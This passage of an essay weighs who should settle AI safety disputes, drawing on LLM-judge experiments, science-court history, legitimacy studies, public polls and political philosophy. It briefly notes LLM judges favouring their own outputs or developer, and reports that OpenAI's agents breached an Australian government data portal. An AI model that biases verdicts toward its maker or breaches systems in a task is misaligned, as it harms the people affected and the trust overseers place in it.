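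The two versions of Claude agreed on 88 of the 99 cases, or 89%, but Lemon won so often that they would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance. Only four of the 14 customers who won under Opus 4.7 also won under Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 was stricter about the burden of proof than Opus 4.7. One customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been unused since 2022. Opus 4.7 treated the card's disuse as strong evidence of fraud. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer had not proved the case. The same difference would matter in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where neither side could prove whether the model had long-range autonomy. A developer that knew how each version treated missing evidence could choose the one most likely to clear it.

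The Kleros researchers suggest averaging out such leanings with panels of several models, perhaps dozens. That would help if the models leaned in different directions. But Kohli's nine models made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about two independent votes, and all three models in the Lemon test favoured the company.

A model that judges its own developer has a more obvious conflict of interest. The developer trains the model, decides when to update it and may know how it will rule. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models tend to rate their own writing above text that human judges consider equally good. This is only indirect evidence that a model would side with its developer. A rival's model could also be biased, either for or against the developer.

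An organiser could test whether a model favours particular developers by giving it the same case file several times with the developers' names exchanged. If the verdict changed with the name, the organiser should exclude the model. The test would be less useful for a famous case, because the model might recognise it from the facts. Both sides should also agree on the exact version of the model before anyone sees its verdict.

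### Dividing one dispute among several bodies

An organiser could split the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute among three adjudicators. Experts would estimate how likely it was that the model could carry out a long attack without human help. A court would decide whether OpenAI's framework required the disputed safeguards for every model with High cyber capability. A public jury would decide how much risk was acceptable.

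The court's answer would determine how much the experts' answer mattered. If the judge accepted OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy. If the judge accepted the literal reading, the safeguards would apply with or without that autonomy, and the experts' estimate would matter only if OpenAI could meet the requirement by documenting a lack of autonomy. The jury's answer would show whether OpenAI's promise was strict enough, not whether OpenAI had kept it, since a company can follow its own framework and still take a risk that the public rejects.

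Waiting for all three bodies after a release would take far too long. The jury could set a limit in advance for a whole class of models, which would also make it less likely to favour or punish a particular company.

The main objection is that the questions cannot be fully separated. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists must decide how much evidence they need to accept a claim, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. OpenAI made such a choice when it required less evidence for High cyber capability than for long-range autonomy. Experts who answered only "yes" or "no" would make the same kind of choice on the public's behalf.

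Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Suppose the jury, rather than the experts, sets the probability of long-range autonomy above which developers should apply safeguards. If the experts put that probability at 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex, the safeguards would apply under a 10% threshold but not under a 50% one.

This answers much of the objection but not all of it. The experts would still need to know whether "long-range" means an attack lasting three hours or three days, and that depends partly on how the framework's wording is interpreted. They would also have to choose which tests to trust. The court could define the term first and let the experts return with questions, but whoever wrote the questions for each body would have considerable influence over the result.

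Americans have tried a similar separation before. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as a science court. Scientists on opposing sides would argue and question each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, who would rule only on the facts and leave policy to elected officials. In 1976 a presidential advisory task force recommended testing the idea.

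The governor of Minnesota, Rudy Perpich, soon offered to hold a science court on a high-voltage power line that farmers were resisting. *The Science Court on Trial in Minnesota* (Casper and Wellstone, 1978) describes how the power companies wanted to discuss health and safety, while the farmers also wanted to discuss whether the line was needed and who should bear its costs. The two sides never agreed on terms, so the hearing did not take place. An AI developer and its critics could easily reach the same deadlock if one side wanted to discuss test results and the other whether anyone should build the model.

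The US Food and Drug Administration got further in 1980, when it asked three outside scientists to hold a public inquiry into the sweetener aspartame. They found aspartame unlikely to cause brain damage, but the rat studies did not allow them to rule out brain tumours, and they recommended withholding approval until there was more research. The agency's new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, interpreted the same studies differently and approved aspartame in 1981.

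The scientists could examine the facts in public, but they also had to judge how much proof of safety was enough, and the commissioner was free to reconsider both. If an AI regulator had the same freedom, a developer that lost before the experts could try to persuade the regulator to reject their findings. A law could prevent this by making the experts' probability estimate binding unless new evidence appeared, while letting the jury set the acceptable limit.

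## Which adjudicators people accept

Even a legally binding verdict may not end a dispute if the losing side and the public deny that the adjudicator had any right to decide. People can accept that right without liking the verdict, so the best way to measure acceptance is to ask those who dislike the adjudicator's verdicts.

The US Supreme Court decided the disputed 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) notes that compliance was swift and that the court's standing did not measurably suffer. The court had built up goodwill through many earlier decisions, which a new body for AI safety disputes would lack. Its first unpopular verdict could therefore do it lasting damage.

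### Experts and user juries on Facebook

Pan and colleagues recruited 93 American Facebook users online and showed each of them four decisions to remove a post or leave it up. They drew the posts from nine on violence, hate speech and misinformation, chosen mainly because people disagreed about them. They told each participant that one decision came from a paid contractor, one from an algorithm, one from a panel of experts and one from a jury of users. They had actually picked the decisions at random, which they revealed only at the end. Participants rated each adjudicator on five statements, such as whether it could be fair and impartial. The lowest and highest possible combined scores were 20 points apart.

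Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than user juries and 1.8 higher than algorithms. They also scored 1.0 higher than contractors, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that juries would do better than experts, because juries represent the users.

Agreement with the verdict mattered more than who gave it. Each step towards agreement on a five-point scale raised the adjudicator's score by about 1.9 points, slightly more than the gap between experts and juries, and the two ends of the scale differed by 7.4 points. Disagreeing with the verdict lowered expert panels' scores about as much as other adjudicators' scores, although a study of 93 people could have missed a modest difference.

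About 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 25% praised the experts' training. But of those who considered the expert panel the most impartial, only 8% cited its independence. The public might therefore accept a captured panel on AI safety without asking who appointed it or who controls its access to evidence.

Seeming impartial was not enough to make people trust an adjudicator. Just over half of the participants called the algorithm the most impartial of the four, but a third called it the least trustworthy. The study predates ChatGPT, so people may now feel differently about a language model acting as a juror.

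Many people have opinions about hate speech, but few have one about whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed a particular safeguard, so agreement with the verdict may matter less to the public in such a technical dispute. It would still matter to OpenAI and the Midas Project, but this experiment is weak evidence of how they would react, because its participants were bystanders.

### What makes a lay jury acceptable

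Martel, Berinsky and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023, reported in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (2025). Each participant rated 20 imaginary adjudicators that would decide whether online content was "harmfully misleading". The researchers told participants to suppose they disagreed with a decision each adjudicator had made. Ratings came from five questions on a seven-point scale, with 4 as the midpoint.

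Each expert panel had 3 members. Lay juries had 3, 30 or 3,000 members, who either had or had not passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. The researchers also varied whether panel and jury members discussed the content before deciding.

| Adjudicator | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Three domain experts who discuss the content | 4.33 |
| Representative jury of 30 who passed the test and discuss | 4.21 |
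| Three domain experts, no discussion | 4.17 |
| Politically balanced jury of 30 who passed the test and discuss | 4.15 |
| Three professional journalists, no discussion | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced jury of three, no test or discussion | 3.61 |
| Representative jury of three, no test or discussion | 3.45 |
| Jury of three platform users, no test or discussion | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
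| Head of the social media company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

The best lay juries did about as well as experts who did not discuss the content, and slightly worse than experts who did. But when participants had to choose between two adjudicators, they picked the best lay juries about as often as the best expert panel (67–68% of the time, versus 66%).

The company's head did no better than a coin flip. That is a poor sign for the current arrangement in AI, where a developer's leaders have the final say on most safety judgments. However, participants may have been thinking of Mark Zuckerberg in particular, since the researchers named him as an example.

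Increasing a lay jury from three members to 30 raised its rating, but increasing it to 3,000 did not raise the rating further, even though the larger jury would reflect public opinion more accurately. In the earlier example, where 40% of the public would accept a certain AI risk, a majority of a 30-person jury would accept it about 10% of the time, and a majority of 3,000 almost never would. An organiser who only wanted public approval could stop at 30 and leave a substantial chance of an unrepresentative verdict.

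Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, and preferred the best lay jury to the best expert panel. Democrats preferred the expert panel, and independents rated the two about equally. But Republicans rated lay juries higher when the members had passed the knowledge test, from which Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans object to who the experts are, not to expertise itself.

The same division could affect an expert panel on AI. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that the parties differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind, although opinion on AI was not polarised. A panel might reduce this problem by publishing its members' backgrounds and including people whom both parties respect.

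The experiment is better evidence about how to design a jury than about how people would rate a jury on AI safety. Its participants never saw an actual verdict, and they were judging a private company's decisions about posts. A wrong verdict on a dangerous AI system could cause deaths, which might make people value expertise more.

### Unequal votes on how an AI model should behave

Sharma, Potter and colleagues, in *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2025), came closer to a stake-weighted vote on AI. They paid 114 American users of generative AI $30 each to consider how a model should describe political videos. Participants saw GPT-4's account of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate and discussed it first with a chatbot and then in groups. Afterwards they had 48 hours to vote on whether to leave the model unchanged, have it give more specific facts, add a way for users to give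 feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four voting systems, with 27 to 30 people in each. Everyone had the same number of tokens in two of the systems, while a fifth of the participants held 80% of the tokens in the other two. The systems used either weighted voting, in which each token counted as one vote, or quadratic voting, in which the number of votes was the square root of the number of tokens spent. Under quadratic voting, four tokens gave two votes and 100 gave ten, which reduces the advantage of large holders without removing it.

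| Voting system | Average satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, 20% hold 80% of tokens | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 3.96 |
| Weighted, 20% hold 80% of tokens | 3.93 |

Participants were about equally satisfied with all four systems, and they gave the highest score to one with unequal tokens. However, distributing tokens equally raised their ratings of political equality by about 0.8 points. They apparently noticed the inequality but did not judge the overall process worse because of it.

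Participants also seemed less worried about unexpected outcomes, mainly when quadratic voting was combined with equal tokens. Worry was 0.48 points lower with quadratic voting and 0.40 points lower with equal tokens, but a further analysis found an extra effect of 1.15 points when the two were combined, which implies that neither helped much alone. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each group was small and there were many ratings to compare.

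The experiment is weak evidence about disputes with large sums at stake. The researchers handed out the tokens, so nobody had bought influence or had a financial interest in the result. The vote was also about preferences, not about whether a system was dangerous or a company had broken a promise. Some participants doubted that developers would carry out the decision, and the same doubt would apply to any advisory verdict on safety.

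### Whom Americans trust to judge AI safety

Surveys cover AI more directly, but the answers depend on the wording and the choices offered. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) is the closest to disputes, because it took place while Anthropic and the US government were arguing over the safety of a new model. Anthropic (2026) and Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, asked about trust in several kinds of decision-maker. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked who should run increasingly capable AI systems.

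| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026, 1,690 adults | General view on "AI safety disputes between the government and AI companies" | Government should have the final say 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Verasight, same survey | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough 56% |
| Anthropic, late 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Trust "to make decisions about how AI is developed and used" | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, AI companies 15% |
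| Fathom, late summer 2025, 2,036 interviews | Trust "to govern AI" | Independent experts 56%, tech companies 50%, federal government 35% |
| Sargent and colleagues, spring 2025, 2,000 adults | "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" was the most common answer |

Independent experts came first in both surveys that included them. Trust in companies is much less certain, at 15% in Anthropic's survey and 50% in Fathom's. Wording may explain part of the gap, since Fathom asked about tech companies and Anthropic about AI companies. Neither sponsor is neutral, but Anthropic had no obvious reason to want such a low figure for companies like itself. More recently, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

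In *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Verasight asked who should have the final say, offering only the government and the companies as choices. The question included a reason for choosing the companies, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", but none for choosing the government. Respondents still chose the government by more than three to one. The parties hardly differed, with 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans choosing the government.

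People can want the government to have the final say without expecting it to do well. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports widespread scepticism about federal policy. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that the parties had switched positions on whether the government can regulate AI effectively. If that reflects which party holds the White House, an adjudicator with close ties to the president might lose half its supporters whenever the presidency changes parties.

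Support for independent checks is broader and steadier. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported outside review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group, 72% told Gallup in 2025 that independent experts should run safety tests. But respondents had to decide for themselves who counts as independent. Some might not count METR as independent, because it relies on developers for access.

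Most of the surveys did not offer a jury of ordinary people as an alternative to experts. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters in both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. The comparison is one-sided, and the poll was commissioned for a new organisation whose founder the AI industry had opposed in a congressional race. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for a group that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the top three choices, ahead of the companies. The 15% of respondents who knew least about current AI put the companies first.

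Evidence about courts is indirect. When Anthropic asked people what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% of respondents put legal liability for harm among their top three choices, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. This suggests support for suing a developer after an accident, but not necessarily for letting a judge decide beforehand whether a model is safe. Pan and colleagues also cite American surveys in which people tended to prefer juries to judges.

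Most of this evidence is American, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary rules with different aims and different authorities. Rules that put safety above innovation had a 12-point advantage, while rules that gave authority to governments had an advantage of only about three points over those that gave it to technology companies. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred the companies, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. As in the Facebook experiment, the content of a decision mattered more to people than who made it.

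Researchers do not appear to have run an experiment in which people compare experts, a citizens' assembly and an elected body as judges of the same AI safety dispute. They could adapt Martel and colleagues' design by telling participants that each body had cleared a model the participants considered dangerous, or blocked one they wanted to use.

### Do people accept stake-weighted verdicts?

There is very little direct evidence on whether people think token holders should judge AI safety, and none of these surveys asked. The nearest result is that 53% of Verasight's respondents thought prediction markets such as Polymarket did more harm than good, while 10% thought the opposite. For AI companies, the figures were 37% and 27%. However, people may dislike prediction markets because they dislike gambling, and most respondents have probably never heard of UMA.

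Many people have kept betting on Polymarket despite public complaints and a lawsuit, but their behaviour is also hard to interpret. They may accept the voters' authority, or they may tolerate bad verdicts because the market is profitable. A researcher could test these explanations by checking whether traders who lost money in a disputed vote left sooner than those who lost the same amount in an undisputed market.

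Polymarket's users chose to bet under its rules. Even if they accepted its verdicts, people whom an unsafe AI system could harm might not accept the result of a token vote, because most of them would never have agreed to one.

### The claims of the affected and the competent

The public may trust the wrong people, so opinion polls cannot settle who ought to decide. Political philosophers have debated that question mainly with elections in mind, but their arguments apply to any body that imposes its decisions on others.

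Many of them hold that people have a claim to a say in decisions that affect them. That claim is strong when a developer releases a system with a small chance of causing a disaster, since most of the people at risk did not choose the system and cannot avoid it. People in other countries have this claim too. A jury of Californians would have given Australians no say, although OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government data portal.

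Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision. By "stake" they meant how much the decision affects a person's interests, whereas stake-weighted voting counts the money a voter has locked up. By their principle, a patient in a hospital that hackers have shut down could deserve more influence than the largest token holder, because the patient can't sell the risk the way a holder can sell tokens.

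In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. He compares voters to a jury that convicts a defendant without considering the evidence. Few people would say the defendant deserves punishment because the court chose the jurors fairly. Similarly, jurors who cannot understand a system card should not rule on an AI model, since they could clear a dangerous one or block a useful one. The argument applies equally to token holders who copy the expected majority and to experts who vote on subjects outside their field.

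David Estlund accepts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know better than others, but denies that knowledge gives them a right to rule. He argues that political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. In the forecasts of extinction from AI, for example, choosing between the risk specialists and the superforecasters would largely determine the answer. Even a well-educated group may also share biases that nobody has noticed. Estlund's objection is weaker when experts have a public record of correct predictions on similar questions.

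Estlund thinks a good procedure must be fair and also tend to reach the right answer. A coin flip treats both sides equally, but it is right only by chance. Critics can reply that his standard also threatens democracy, because reasonable people may object to obeying an ill-informed majority.

Hélène Landemore, who has proposed a worldwide citizens' assembly on AI, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large, varied group can judge better than a few experts because its members think about a problem in different ways. She draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that a random group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals under certain conditions. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem does not support that conclusion about real groups.

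One of the theorem's conditions is that everyone can recognise a better answer when somebody offers it. Jurors could often do so if a witness described a harm a developer had overlooked. They would find it much harder if two security specialists disagreed about whether an attack would work. Landemore's argument is therefore more convincing for identifying the risks that matter to people than for measuring what a model can do.

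Requiring jurors to pass a test, as in Martel and colleagues' most popular juries, would answer part of Brennan's objection. It would also raise Estlund's worry about hidden bias again, because people with less schooling would probably fail more often and their views would be missing from the jury. An organiser could avoid this by drawing the jurors first and then teaching them until they could pass, which would take longer but keep the jury representative.
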